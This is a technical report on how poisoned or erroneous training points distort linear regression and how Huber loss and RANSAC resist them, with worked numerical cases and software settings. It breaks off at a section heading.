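# Defending regression against contaminated training data: Huber loss, RANSAC, reject-on-negative-impact and trimmed loss

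## How a few bad points distort a regression, and what a defence has to assume

Linear regression predicts one number, the response, from other numbers, the features. It fits a straight line, or a flat surface when there are several features, to past examples called the training data, and uses the fit to predict new cases. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that, as recently as 2022, more than half of the papers reporting any method in medicine, agriculture, the social sciences and the humanities used linear regression. The standard way of fitting it gives every training example equal weight.

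A few bad entries, whether accidental or planted, can therefore move the line far from where the rest of the data would put it. Several methods limit the damage. Huber loss reduces the pull of points far from the line. RANSAC fits many small random samples and keeps a fit that passes close to most of the points. Reject on negative impact, or RONI, drops a point if training on it worsens predictions on other data. Trimmed loss fits the line only to the points closest to it. All of these methods depend on an assumption about what bad points look like, and an attacker who guesses the assumption can try to violate it.

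### Least squares and ridge regression

With one feature x, the model is a line, y = wx + b, with slope w and intercept b. The residual of a point is its observed response minus the response that the line predicts. Least squares chooses w and b to minimize the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals. According to Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, least squares is popular because it has an explicit formula and is optimal when the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

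With one feature, the slope is w = Sxy/Sxx. Sxx is the sum of the squared deviations of the feature from its average, and Sxy is the sum, over all points, of the feature's deviation from its average times the response's deviation from its average. The intercept b is chosen so that the line passes through the point given by the two averages.

The running example uses eight points: (1,1.5), (2,1.5), (3,2.5), (4,4.5), (5,4.5), (6,6.5), (7,7.5) and (8,7.5). Features and responses both average 4.5, and Sxx and Sxy both equal 42, so the least-squares line is exactly y = x. Every point lies 0.5 above or below the line, so the MSE is 0.25. "Clean MSE" always means the MSE on these eight points, whatever else the training data contained.

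Least squares is vulnerable to bad points because it squares the residuals. A point 10 units from the line adds 100 to the total, as much as 400 points at the usual distance of 0.5. Case A adds two such points, (4,14) and (5,15). If the line stayed at y = x, the squared residuals would total 202, with 200 coming from the two added points. Raising the whole line by 2 cuts their contribution from 200 to 128 and increases that of the eight clean points from 2 to 34, so the total falls by 40. No other line gives a lower total, so least squares returns y = x + 2. The clean MSE is now 4.25, seventeen times what it was, and the line passes above every clean point.

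This also follows because the residuals of any least-squares line with an intercept add up to zero. In Case A, each bad point has a residual of +8 from the new line, so the clean residuals must add up to −16, which puts the clean points 2 units below the line on average.

Ridge regression is a common variant that penalises steep slopes to keep a model with many features from fitting noise. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), a study of poisoning in linear regression, uses a form that minimises MSE + (λ/2)w², where the analyst chooses λ ≥ 0. With one feature and n training points, the slope becomes Sxy/(Sxx + nλ/2), so λ = 1 reduces the clean slope from 1 to 42/46, or about 0.91. The penalty does not defend against bad points, because it depends only on the slope and treats all points alike. In Case A, the ridge line still passes through the average point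 (4.5, 6.5), two units too high, however large λ is.

### Errors, attackers and their share of the data

Many bad points are accidents. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe five length measurements with an average of 6.29, which jumps to 17.65 when 6.31 is recorded as 63.1. Errors in the features also do harm. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) points out that ordinary measurement error moves a point sideways without a matching change in its response, which takes it off the line. Such accidents follow no plan, and some cancel out.

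An adversary's points can all push the fitted line the same way. In the setting that Jagielski and colleagues study, the attacker adds points to the training data and chooses both their features and their responses, within the range that genuine data cover. The aim is to make the model's predictions on uncontaminated data as bad as possible. This is a two-level problem, because the attacker has to work out which line the victim would fit for each candidate set of points. Security researchers call this an availability attack, as opposed to one that spoils the predictions only for a few chosen cases. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that a victim who notices the poisoning may throw the training set away, which ends the attack. An attacker can therefore do better in some cases by planting more points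 that are each less conspicuous.

Predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, is a realistic setting for poisoning. The drug has a narrow safe range, with too much causing bleeding and too little allowing clots. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) built a dosing model from the records of 4,043 patients and tested it on 1,009 others, checking how often the predicted dose came within 20% of the dose that had proved right for the patient. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020), 59 contributors assembled the warfarin dataset, each supplying 1.7% of the data on average. When people collect data by hand, how much a contributor can poison the result is proportional to their share of the data. One dishonest contributor with an average share could corrupt 1.7% of the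 records, and it would take about twelve to corrupt a fifth of them.

From here on, this report measures contamination by the poisoning rate, p/(n+p), where p is the number of poisoned points and n is the number of clean ones. Papers use different measures. Jagielski and colleagues use both this rate and the ratio p/n, and their printed formula for the rate has n in the numerator instead of p. With two poisoned points and eight clean ones, the rate is 20% and the ratio is 25%, a large enough difference to make a comparison between studies misleading.

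It also matters whether the attacker adds points or alters existing ones. A contributor who falsifies a genuine patient record removes a good point as well as adding a bad one. In the running example, changing (4,4.5) to (4,14) and (5,4.5) to (5,15), rather than adding the two bad points, would raise the centre of the line by 2.5 instead of 2 and make the bad share two in eight, or 25%. An attacker may also control only the responses or only the features.

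Researchers disagree about how much contamination a defender should plan for. Jagielski and colleagues consider rates up to 20%, arguing that attackers can usually control only a small fraction of participants. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider higher rates, because training data often come from sensors of the same few makes, and an attacker who can break into one device can break into many with little extra effort. The 20% limit is more plausible for the warfarin contributors than for a factory full of identical sensors.

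### Where a bad point can sit

How strongly a point pulls on the line depends on its position as well as its residual. Huang and colleagues write a point's influence on a coefficient as the product of a leverage-like term and the residual. For the slope of a one-feature line, this product is (x − average x)/Sxx times the residual, and it measures how fast the slope changes as the point gains weight. In Case A, the bad points have features 4 and 5, half a unit on either side of the average. Their influences on the slope, −0.094 and +0.094, cancel, so only the intercept is distorted. A point with ordinary features and an extreme response, like these two, is called a vertical outlier.

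A leverage point has extreme features. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) distinguishes good leverage points, which follow the pattern of the majority, from bad ones, which do not. In the running example, (20,20) would be a good leverage point and would help to estimate the slope. Case B instead adds two bad leverage points, both at (20,0). The average feature is then 7.6, Sxx is 426.4 and Sxy is −69.6, so the slope falls from 1 to −0.163 and the line becomes y = 4.84 − 0.163x. The clean MSE rises to 7.51, which is worse than the 5.5 from ignoring the feature and always predicting the average clean response, 4.5.

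The two bad points lie 20 units below the correct line, y = x, but only 1.58 below the fitted line, which they have pulled towards themselves. Six of the eight clean points have larger residuals than that. The largest belongs to (8,7.5), at 3.97, followed by (7,7.5), so anyone looking for bad points by listing the largest residuals would find two clean ones first. Ridge regression with λ = 1 only changes the slope from −0.163 to −0.161.

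Rousseeuw and Hubert show the same effect in astronomical data. They plot the light intensity of 47 stars in one cluster against surface temperature, both as logarithms. Most of the stars form a band that slopes upward, but four giant stars far off to one side make the least-squares line slope downward. The giants' residuals are no larger than those of some stars in the main band. A "bad" point also need not be a mistake, since the measurements of the giants are correct but the stars belong to a different population from the one the line should describe.

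The last position, a low-residual poison, is the hardest for a defence because the poisoned point is about as close to the correct line as clean points are. Case C adds two exact copies of a genuine point, (8,7.5). The fitted line becomes y = 0.136 + 0.955x, and the clean MSE rises from 0.25 to 0.265. The damage has to be mild with so few poisoned points, since a point near the correct line has a small residual and therefore little effect on the fit. The two copies and the original have the smallest residuals of all ten points, at 0.27.

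| | Added points | Least-squares line | Clean MSE | Residual of added points from the fitted line | Residual of added points from y = x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | y = x | 0.25 | – | – |
| Case A | (4,14), (5,15) | y = 2 + x | 4.25 | +8, +8 | +10, +10 |
| Case B | (20,0) twice | y = 4.84 − 0.163x | 7.51 | −1.58 each | −20 each |
| Case C | (8,7.5) twice | y = 0.136 + 0.955x | 0.265 | −0.27 each | −0.5 each |

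The literature often describes poisoned points as "not outliers", which can mean two things. It can mean that the features and the response each look ordinary when inspected separately. In the running example, the point (1,7.5) is not an outlier in this sense, because its feature and response values each occur in other points. Yet it lies 6.5 units above the correct line, and adding it twice would cut the slope to 0.41 and raise the clean MSE to 2.87. The phrase can also mean that the point has a small residual from the correct line, as in Case C.

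Jagielski and colleagues call their attack points "inliers" and describe them as very similar to the true data. In one of their attacks, they draw points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, but then push the features to the ends of their ranges and set the response to whichever end makes the error largest. These points stay within the permitted range of every variable but can still lie far from the correct line. A defence that catches them may still miss points like those in Case C.

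### Masking

In masking, bad points hide one another because together they have moved the fit. In the opposite error, swamping, good points look bad because the fit has moved away from them. The large residuals of (7,7.5) and (8,7.5) in Case B are an example of swamping.

In Case B, removing points one at a time does not expose the bad points, because they mask each other. Removing one of the two moves the slope from −0.163 to −0.078, a change of 0.085, while removing the genuine point (1,1.5) moves it by 0.062 in the other direction. These changes are too close in size for either point to stand out, although removing both bad points together would move the slope by 1.16. The influence formula ranks the genuine point above the bad ones, giving it a score of 0.049 in absolute value and each bad point 0.046, so a search for the single most influential point would pick a genuine one.

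Hubert and colleagues remark that many people find this hard to believe because they expect outliers to stick out. They describe how Philips measured nine characteristics of 677 metal parts from a new production line. The standard distance of each part from the average showed a few isolated oddities. Distances from a robust estimate of the average showed a group of deviant parts, between the 491st and the 565th, and the engineers could then investigate what had happened in production. With nine measurements per part, nobody could have found the group by looking at a plot.

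### How much contamination a method can take

The usual measure of a method's resistance to bad points is its breakdown point, the smallest share of them that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces two versions of it to a 1983 paper by Donoho and Huber. Bad points replace good ones in the first version and are added to them in the second, where the share is the number of bad points divided by the total number of points, as in the poisoning rate.

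A single point can shift a least-squares fit by any amount. If an attacker adds a point with feature 4.5 and response 4.5 + D to the eight clean points, the whole line rises by D/9, and D can be as large as the attacker likes. One point is a negligible share of a large dataset, so the breakdown point of least squares is 0%. The highest breakdown point that any reasonable method can reach is about 50%, because the right pattern can be identified from the data only if most of the points are clean.

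A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, and a finite estimate can still be useless, as in Case B. An attacker who must keep to plausible values has no reason to aim for an infinite one anyway. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical measure pessimistic by construction because it considers only the worst possible contamination. They instead ask how many observations somebody would have to change to move an estimate by a set amount, and they also compute the largest shift that a given number of changed observations can cause. Their formulas cover estimates of an average or a spread, and tests built on them, but the same question applies to a regression line. In the running example, if the harm that matters is a slope of the wrong sign, one added point at (20,0) is enough, a contamination rate of one in nine.

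Real datasets can be more fragile than that. Huang and colleagues cite an influential microcredit trial with more than 16,500 households, in which dropping 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, reverses the sign of the result and makes it statistically significant. Nobody had tampered with those data, but an attacker would need to do little to overturn a conclusion that rests on so few points, whatever the method's breakdown point.

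### What a defence has to assume

Defences fall roughly into two families. Robust fitting keeps all the data but reduces the influence of bad points, while data sanitisation removes suspect points before the final fit. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes a similar distinction in its guide to attacks on machine learning, and says that sanitisation assumes poisoned samples typically differ from the regular samples that the attacker does not control. The two families overlap, since NIST counts trimmed loss as robust training even though the method leaves points out of the fit.

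Hubert and colleagues regard robust fitting and outlier detection as essentially equivalent tasks. Outliers can be identified by their large residuals from a robust fit, and if the outliers are correctly identified first, an ordinary fit can be run without them. Hubert and colleagues prefer to start with the fit, because finding enough good points is easier than finding all the bad ones. The equivalence holds for what they call "the outliers that matter" and for points that stand apart from the majority once the right line is known.

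Case A meets that condition, and the bad points have large residuals even from the spoiled line. Case B also meets it, but only for a defence that can find a line the bad points have not moved. Case C fails it because the poisoned points have the same features and response as a real point, so no rule based only on the values can distinguish them from the real one. A rule that deletes duplicates would also delete two patients who happened to have the same record.

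Most defences also assume something about how much of the data is poisoned. Müller and colleagues stress that a defender does not know the poisoning rate, which may well be zero, so a defence should not depend much on guessing it correctly and should do little harm to clean data. Some defences partly avoid this problem by using a trusted set, a small set of points known to be uncontaminated, but someone has to obtain that set and vouch for it. Case C also requires knowing where a record came from, which in the warfarin data would mean knowing which of the 59 contributors supplied it.

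## Fitting with Huber loss: limiting the pull of large residuals

Huber loss caps how much a point with a large residual can pull on the fitted line. The statistician Peter Huber introduced it in 1964 for estimating a single average. Huber (1973) extended it to regression in *Robust Regression*. His large-sample approximations agreed closely with simulations, in most cases with as few as four observations per coefficient. Fitting with Huber loss belongs to a family of methods called M-estimation.

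### The loss and its weights

For a residual r and a threshold T, the Huber loss is

- r²/2 when |r| is at most T
- T|r| − T²/2 when |r| is larger than T

The loss is quadratic near the line and linear further out, and the constant T²/2 makes the two pieces join smoothly. With T = 1, a residual of 10 has a loss of 9.5, compared with 50 under the quadratic formula.

The derivative of the loss measures how hard a point pulls on the fitted line. It equals the residual r clipped to the range from −T to T, so the pull stops growing once the residual passes the threshold. The pulls balance at the fitted line. With one feature, this means the clipped residuals add up to zero, and so do their products with the feature values. Least squares meets the same two conditions with unclipped residuals.

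Multiplying a residual r by the weight min(1, T/|r|) also clips it at the threshold T. A Huber fit is therefore a weighted least-squares fit. Points within the threshold have full weight, a point at ten times the threshold has a weight of 0.1, and no point has a weight of zero.

### The fitting loop

The weights depend on the residuals, and the residuals depend on the line, so the usual algorithm alternates between them. SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, a software manual, describes this loop under its standard name, iteratively reweighted least squares:

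1. Fit a starting line, usually by least squares.
2. Compute the residual of every point.
3. Estimate the noise scale from the residuals and multiply it by a chosen constant to get T. Skip this step if T is fixed in advance.
4. Give each point the weight min(1, T/|r|).
5. Refit the line by weighted least squares.
6. Go back to step 2 until the coefficients stop changing.

In Case A, with T fixed at 1, the loop starts from the least-squares line y = x + 2. The two bad points have residuals of 8, so each gets a weight of 0.125. The clean points lie 1.5 or 2.5 below the line, which is also beyond the threshold, so they get weights of 0.67 or 0.4. Refitting gives y = x + 0.67. The next two rounds lower the intercept to 0.32 and then 0.25, where it settles.

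At that line, the clean residuals are 0.25 or −0.75 and add up to −2, while each bad point contributes a clipped residual of +1. The clean MSE is 0.31, compared with 4.25 for least squares and 0.25 without any bad points. Moving the bad points from 10 to 1,000 units above the correct line would not change the fit.

Some error remains because both bad points still pull the line upwards. If p bad points pull at full strength and n clean points stay within the threshold T, the line rises by T × p/n, which is T/4 here. An attacker limited to ordinary feature values can therefore increase the error further only by adding more points.

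### The same fit as a penalised correction

Huber fitting is equivalent to ordinary least squares in which each point has its own correction c, which the analyst may subtract from its response subject to a penalty. The fit chooses the line and the corrections to minimise the sum of (r − c)²/2 + T|c|, where r is the point's residual before correction. If the residual is within the threshold T, the best correction is zero. If it is larger, the best correction reduces the residual to exactly T or −T, and the point's term in the sum becomes T|r| − T²/2, the Huber loss.

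In Case A, each bad point ends up with a residual of 9.75 and a correction of 8.75. Subtracting the corrections turns (4,14) and (5,15) into (4,5.25) and (5,6.25). Ordinary least squares on the corrected data then gives y = x + 0.25.

This form shows that the method assumes contamination consists of a few large errors in the responses, and that it has no correction for the features. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, describe a class of estimators that use such penalised corrections, and note that the guarantees for these estimators assume uncontaminated features.

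### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how noisy the data are. Converting responses from metres to centimetres makes every residual 100 times larger, so the same threshold clips nearly all of them. Analysts therefore set the threshold as a multiple of the noise scale, usually 1.345 (or 1.35, rounded).

The multiple of 1.345 is a compromise, because clipping discards some information when the errors are Gaussian. It gives the fit 95% statistical efficiency, so a Huber fit to 100 clean points is about as precise as a least-squares fit to 95. It clips about 18% of clean points. Efficiency is 90% at a multiple of 1 and 99% at a multiple of 2. As the multiple approaches zero, efficiency falls to 64% and the method becomes least absolute deviation, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals.

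A higher threshold lets an attack shift the line further. In Case A, the shift is T/4 for any threshold T between two-thirds and 8, so T = 2 doubles it to 0.5 and T = 8 gives the least-squares line again. Lowering the threshold helps only until it reaches two-thirds. Below that, the fit also clips the four clean points under the line, which reduces their pull, and the line moves back up towards y = x + 0.5.

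Huber proved in 1964 that, for estimating an average, his loss has the smallest worst-case variance when a known share of otherwise Gaussian data comes from some other symmetric distribution. The best multiple depends on that share, falling from about 1.40 at a contamination rate of 5% to 0.86 at 20%. According to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2015), the result assumes that the noise scale is known and that the contamination is symmetric, which means it causes no systematic error. An attacker has every reason to put all the points on one side, as in Case A, so the proof does not cover poisoning.

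### Estimating the noise scale

Bad points also distort the estimate of the noise. The standard deviation of the residuals is a poor choice because it squares them. In Case A, a loop that set the threshold to 1.35 times the standard deviation would settle at a threshold of 5.5 and a shift of 1.37.

By default, SAS divides the median absolute residual by 0.6745 so that it matches the standard deviation when the errors are Gaussian. On the eight clean points, this gives 0.5/0.6745, or 0.74, and 1.35 times that is 1.0. The standard setting would therefore produce the fixed threshold of 1 if there were no bad points. With the bad points included, the loop settles at a threshold of about 2 and the line y = x + 0.5. The bad points distort the median far less than the standard deviation, but the attacker still shifts the line twice as far as a correct noise scale would allow.

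The Python library scikit-learn estimates the scale differently, treating it as one more unknown in a single minimisation. scikit-learn's *HuberRegressor* has these main settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| epsilon | 1.35 | threshold in noise units; the minimum is 1 |
| alpha | 0.0001 | strength of a ridge penalty on the slopes |
| max_iter | 100 | maximum number of optimisation steps |
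| tol | 0.00001 | how close to balance the pulls must be before it stops |

On Case A, the defaults give a noise scale of 0.61, a threshold of 0.82 and the line y = x + 0.20. Scikit-learn's user guide, *Linear Models*, warns that the library's SGDRegressor also offers a Huber loss but does not estimate the scale. SGDRegressor users therefore have to reset the threshold whenever they change the units of the data.

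### Why extreme features defeat the method

In Case B, both bad points are at (20,0). With a threshold of 1, the Huber fit is y = 5.04 − 0.227x. Its clean MSE is 8.40, worse than the 7.51 of undefended least squares. The bad points lie only 0.49 from this line, so they have full weight, while the loop gives the genuine point (8,7.5) a weight of 0.23.

The second balance condition explains the failure. A point's influence on the slope is its clipped residual multiplied by its feature, which is not clipped. If the line stayed near y = x, each bad point would have a residual of about −20. Clipping would reduce this to −1, but multiplying by the feature would give −20 again, so the two bad points would contribute −40. With residuals clipped to at most 1, the clean points can contribute no more than 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36, which is too little to balance the bad points. The line therefore has to tilt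 down until it passes within one unit of (20,0), where the bad residuals are small enough to need no clipping.

Changing the threshold T would not prevent this, because T multiplies the 40 and the 36 equally. Lowering T makes the result worse because it weakens the pull of the clean points even more, and the slope falls to −0.28 as T approaches zero.

By the same arithmetic, a single bad point with a feature above 36 would be enough to control the line, and the attacker could move the line as far as they liked by changing that point's response. The breakdown point of Huber regression is therefore 0%, the same as for least squares. Pensia and colleagues note that this classical result applies to every convex loss of this kind, including least absolute deviation. SAS's *M Estimation* states that the method is not robust to leverage points but is popular where they are not an issue.

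Estimating the noise scale does not help in Case B either. The median absolute residual from the least-squares line gives a scale of 3.33 and a threshold of about 4.5. No residual is larger than 3.97, so every weight is 1 and the loop returns the least-squares line. More iterations would not change the fit, although NCSS's *Robust Regression*, another software manual, recommends at least five because outliers can mask one another.

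| Fit | Case A line | Clean MSE | Case B line | Clean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | y = x + 2 | 4.25 | y = 4.84 − 0.163x | 7.51 |
| Huber, threshold fixed at 1 | y = x + 0.25 | 0.31 | y = 5.04 − 0.227x | 8.40 |
| Huber, scale from median residual | y = x + 0.50 | 0.50 | y = 4.84 − 0.163x | 7.51 |
| Huber, scikit-learn defaults | y = x + 0.20 | 0.29 | y = 4.62 − 0.163x | 7.72 |

Leverage points do not always ruin a Huber fit, however. An example in the scikit-learn documentation has 200 points and two features. Four of the points have feature values between 10 and 20 and responses far too low for those values. The true slopes are 20.5 and 34.2. Least squares estimates −1.9 and 7.0, while Huber regression estimates 17.8 and 31.0. Under Huber loss, four bad points at these distances cannot outweigh the 196 clean ones. The Huber estimates are still off by about 3, roughly ten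 times the error that noise alone would cause.

In Case C, the copied points have small residuals and no residual reaches the threshold of 1, so the Huber fit is identical to the least-squares fit.

### What theory guarantees when only the responses are bad

Recent theory helps show how much of the problem comes from the features. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies data whose features are clean but whose responses an adversary can corrupt after seeing the features. It cites an earlier proof that Huber regression then estimates the slopes with an error of order σ(√(d/N) + ε), up to a logarithmic factor, where σ is the noise scale, d the number of features, N the number of training points and ε the share of corrupted responses.

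The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. The second term is proportional to the corrupted share, for the same reason as the shift in Case A, and does not shrink with more data. With 10,000 points and four features, √(d/N) is 0.02, so the second term is larger once more than about 2% of the points are corrupted. The bound does not depend on the size of the false responses.

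No method can improve on this order of error if the adversary also chooses which responses to corrupt. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a better estimator exists when the corrupted responses are selected at random. It concentrates on points with extreme features, where an error of a given size in the response tilts the fitted line less. But it has to search every direction in the feature space, which is infeasible with many features. They also give formal evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better than order σε. Huber regression is therefore close to the best that is practical against an attacker who controls only responses.

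The same result complicates the repairs for leverage points. Extreme feature values are the most informative when they are genuine, but the repairs all limit their influence.

### Repairs for leverage points

Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, list bounded-influence estimators and MM-estimators as long-standing alternatives to plain M-estimation. A bounded-influence estimator gives each point a second weight that falls as its features become more extreme. In Case B, the median feature is 5.5, and a second weight of min(1, 4.5/|x − 5.5|) is 1 for every clean point and 0.31 for the bad ones. With T = 1, the fit becomes y = 0.98 + 0.76x, which the bad points still tilt, but the clean MSE drops from 8.40 to 0.57.

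The second weight depends only on the features, so it downweights a good leverage point such as (20,20) as much as it does (20,0). Adding (20,20) to the clean data would raise Sxx from 42 to 256 and cut the variance of the slope to a sixth. Downweighting the point loses much of that gain.

MM-estimation changes the starting line and the loss instead. It starts from a high-breakdown fit, a line that minimizes a robust measure of the residuals' spread. It estimates the noise scale from that fit and holds it fixed, then runs the reweighting loop with a loss that levels off, so distant points get zero weight. One such loss is Tukey's biweight, for which NCSS sets the weight to zero beyond 4.685 noise units. In Case B, starting at y = x gives a noise scale of 0.74 and a cut-off of 3.5. The bad points are 20 units away, so they get no weight and the fit stays at y = x.

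A good starting line would not be enough to fix the Huber fit in Case B. Huber loss is convex, so it has no false minima where the loop could get stuck, and with a fixed threshold the loop reaches the same bad line from any start. A loss that levels off does have false minima, which is why MM-estimation depends on the computationally intensive first step.

Simple screening is a weak substitute for that step. Stata's *rreg* first drops points with a Cook's distance above 1, then runs Huber iterations followed by biweight ones. Cook's distance measures how far all the predictions move when one point is left out. A single bad point at (20,0) would have a distance of about 20 and be dropped. With two of them, as in Case B, each has a distance of only 0.24 and is kept, because leaving one out barely moves the line while the other is still there.

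### Filtering the features before a Huber fit

Pensia and colleagues quote Huber's own doubts about high-breakdown regression. He thought that a statistician who finds a sizeable minority group should disentangle it from the rest of the data, not suppress it. Their own repair keeps his loss and cleans the features first:

1. Pair up the points and subtract one from the other in each pair, which makes the noise symmetric.
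2. Find the direction in which the features of the differenced points spread out most. Remove points at random, favouring those far out in that direction, and repeat until no direction has an abnormal spread.
3. Run Huber regression on what remains.

The proof covers strong contamination, which *RobustLDS* (2026) defines as an adversary inspecting the whole dataset and then altering up to a fraction ε of the points in any way. With high probability, the error in the slopes is at most a constant times T(√(d log d/N) + ε^(3/4)), plus a small term for the chance of failure. If the features are Gaussian, ε^(3/4) improves to ε√log(1/ε), almost the rate for clean features. The proof therefore gives a defence with a breakdown point of 0% a guarantee against bad features and bad responses together.

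The theorem has demanding conditions. The noise must be independent of the features, and the features must not have very heavy tails. The analyst needs to know how the genuine features vary together (their covariance) and to have an upper limit on ε. If the covariance is known only to within a factor of two, the contamination term worsens to √ε, so cutting the poisoning rate to a sixteenth reduces the term to a quarter instead of an eighth. The guarantee also holds only when ε is below an unspecified small constant, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how much error to expect at a rate of 10%, for example.

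Pensia and colleagues also simulated that rate, with 200 points and 40 features. They corrupted 20 responses and gave half of those points extreme features. Filtering out 30 points substantially lowered the error of Huber regression. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) adapted the test and confirmed the improvement, but an unfiltered estimator that discards the largest losses did even better.

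## Fitting with RANSAC: searching for a subset that most points agree with

A Huber fit uses every point, so a point with extreme enough features can still control the fit. RANSAC (random sample consensus) instead starts from small random samples. *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) introduced it to work out a camera's position from the landmarks in its photograph. The software that found the landmarks sometimes mistook one object for another, and such errors do not average out.

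Fischler and Bolles illustrate the difficulty with seven points, six of them valid. The seventh, at (10,2), is an error, which they call a "poisoned point" although it was not planted deliberately. The usual remedy at the time was to fit by least squares, drop the point with the largest residual and repeat. Here, this drops three valid points, (4,4), (3,3) and (0,0), and ends with a nearly flat line fitted to the error and the other three valid points. As in Case B, the bad point has extreme features, so it has pulled the line towards itself before any point is dropped.

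### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of m points, usually the fewest that determine the model. A line needs two.
2. Fit the model to the sample.
3. Count the points in the whole dataset whose residuals from this model are no larger than a threshold T. These points are the model's supporters.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, and keep the candidate with the most supporters.
5. Refit by least squares to the supporters of that candidate.

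In the original version, the search stops as soon as a candidate has enough supporters. If no candidate does, the analyst either uses the one with the most supporters or reports failure.

Case B has ten points, the eight clean ones and two at (20,0), which makes 45 possible pairs. With T = 1, four of them turn out as follows:

| Pair drawn | Line | Clean supporters | Bad supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
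| (1,1.5), (8,7.5) | y = 0.64 + 0.86x | 8 | 0 |
| (4,4.5), (20,0) | y = 5.63 − 0.28x | 2 | 2 |
| (1,1.5), (2,1.5) | y = 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| (20,0), (20,0) | none | – | – |

The first pair has all eight clean points as supporters, and refitting to them gives y = x, with a clean MSE of 0.25, compared with 8.40 for Huber loss with the same threshold. No line through (20,0) and a clean point has more than four supporters, so the bad points cannot determine which line RANSAC selects. Their extreme features give them no extra influence here, because RANSAC never fits a line to all the data at once.

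The third pair is clean but useless because its two points are so close together that their noise determines the slope. The last pair is the same location twice and does not determine a line, so the software has to discard it.

RANSAC also recovers y = x exactly in Case A, where Huber loss left the line a quarter of a unit too high. In Case C, the two copies of (8,7.5) count as inliers for every good candidate line and enter the refit with full weight, so RANSAC returns the ordinary least-squares line.

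### How many samples to draw

Let w be the share of clean points. A sample of m points is entirely clean with probability of about w^m, so k samples all contain at least one bad point with probability (1 − w^m)^k. Setting this equal to 1 minus the desired confidence and solving for k gives

k = log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − w^m)

For Case B, w = 0.8 and m = 2, which gives 4.5 draws at 99% confidence, rounded up to five. Fischler and Bolles also derive the average number of draws needed to get the first clean sample, 1/w^m. The standard deviation is almost as large, so they suggest allowing two or three times the average.

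The term w^m is an approximation, because drawing one clean point leaves fewer for the next draw. In Case B, the exact chance of a clean pair is 8/10 × 7/9, or 62%, instead of 64%, and five draws are still needed. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys show in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion* (2025) that the error grows when samples are large, data are few and clean points are scarce. They fitted ellipses, which need five points each, to 100 points of which only 20 were clean. The exact formula required 49% more draws and raised their accuracy score by 4% to 6%. Of the 22 open-source implementations they checked, including scikit-learn's, only two used the exact probability.

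Both formulas count clean samples, but a clean sample does not always give a good line. Of the 28 clean pairs in Case B, only 13 give a line with all eight clean points as supporters. Five draws have an 82% chance of including at least one of those 13 pairs, and reaching 99% takes 14 draws.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should be just wide enough to cover ordinary noise. Fischler and Bolles suggest perturbing the data, refitting, measuring the resulting deviations and setting T one or two standard deviations above their average. *RANSAC Scoring Done Right* (Pritts, Seegräber and Köser, 2026) cites rules of thumb of about two to three standard deviations of the noise. The clean points in the running example all lie 0.5 from the correct line, so T = 1 is two standard deviations, at the lower end of that range.

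Trying all 45 pairs in Case B at several thresholds shows how much depends on this choice:

| Threshold | Most supporters, line through two clean points | Most supporters, line through (20,0) | Clean MSE after refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | above 8 |

When the threshold is too narrow, even good candidate lines exclude some clean points, and the refit uses only five points. When it is too wide, a line through the bad points also counts clean points as inliers. At T = 4, the winning line slopes downward and fits the clean data worse than undefended least squares, which had a clean MSE of 7.51.

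A wide threshold also lets bad points into the final refit. If p bad points with ordinary features all sit above the line, just inside the threshold, they raise it by roughly T × p/(n+p). At a poisoning rate of 20%, the line rises by about 0.2 for T = 1 and 0.5 for T = 2.5.

The scikit-learn source code, in Debian's *_ransac.py*, has these main settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
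| min_samples | number of features + 1 | sample size m |
| residual_threshold | median absolute deviation of the responses | threshold T |
| max_trials | 100 | upper limit on the number of draws |
| stop_probability | 0.99 | confidence in the formula for k |
| stop_n_inliers | none | stops once a candidate has this many supporters |

The default threshold is the median distance of the responses from their median, computed before any line is fitted. It therefore measures the response's total variation, most of which usually comes from the features. In Case B it is 2.5, five times the distance of any clean point from the correct line. The default still recovers y = x there, but with only eight points within the threshold, against seven for a competing line. Users who know roughly how noisy their data are should set the threshold themselves.

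### When to stop

The formula for k depends on the clean share w, which the defender does not know. Scikit-learn estimates w from the best candidate so far, so the search tends to continue while it has found only mediocre lines. With T = 1 in Case B, a first candidate with four supporters out of ten lowers the limit from 100 draws to 27, one with six lowers it to 11, and one with eight lowers it to five.

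This rule assumes that supporters are clean. At T = 4, a line through (20,0) with nine supporters would give an estimate that 90% of the data are clean, and the search would stop after three draws.

Fischler and Bolles instead set a minimum number of supporters in advance. They assume that any given point has less than a 50% chance of falling within the threshold of a wrong model. The chance that five points beyond the original sample all do so is then below 0.5^5, or about 3%, so they consider five extra supporters good evidence for a model. A line is fitted to a sample of two points, so a candidate line needs seven supporters in total. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if points fall near a wrong line independently of one another.

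### The cost of many features

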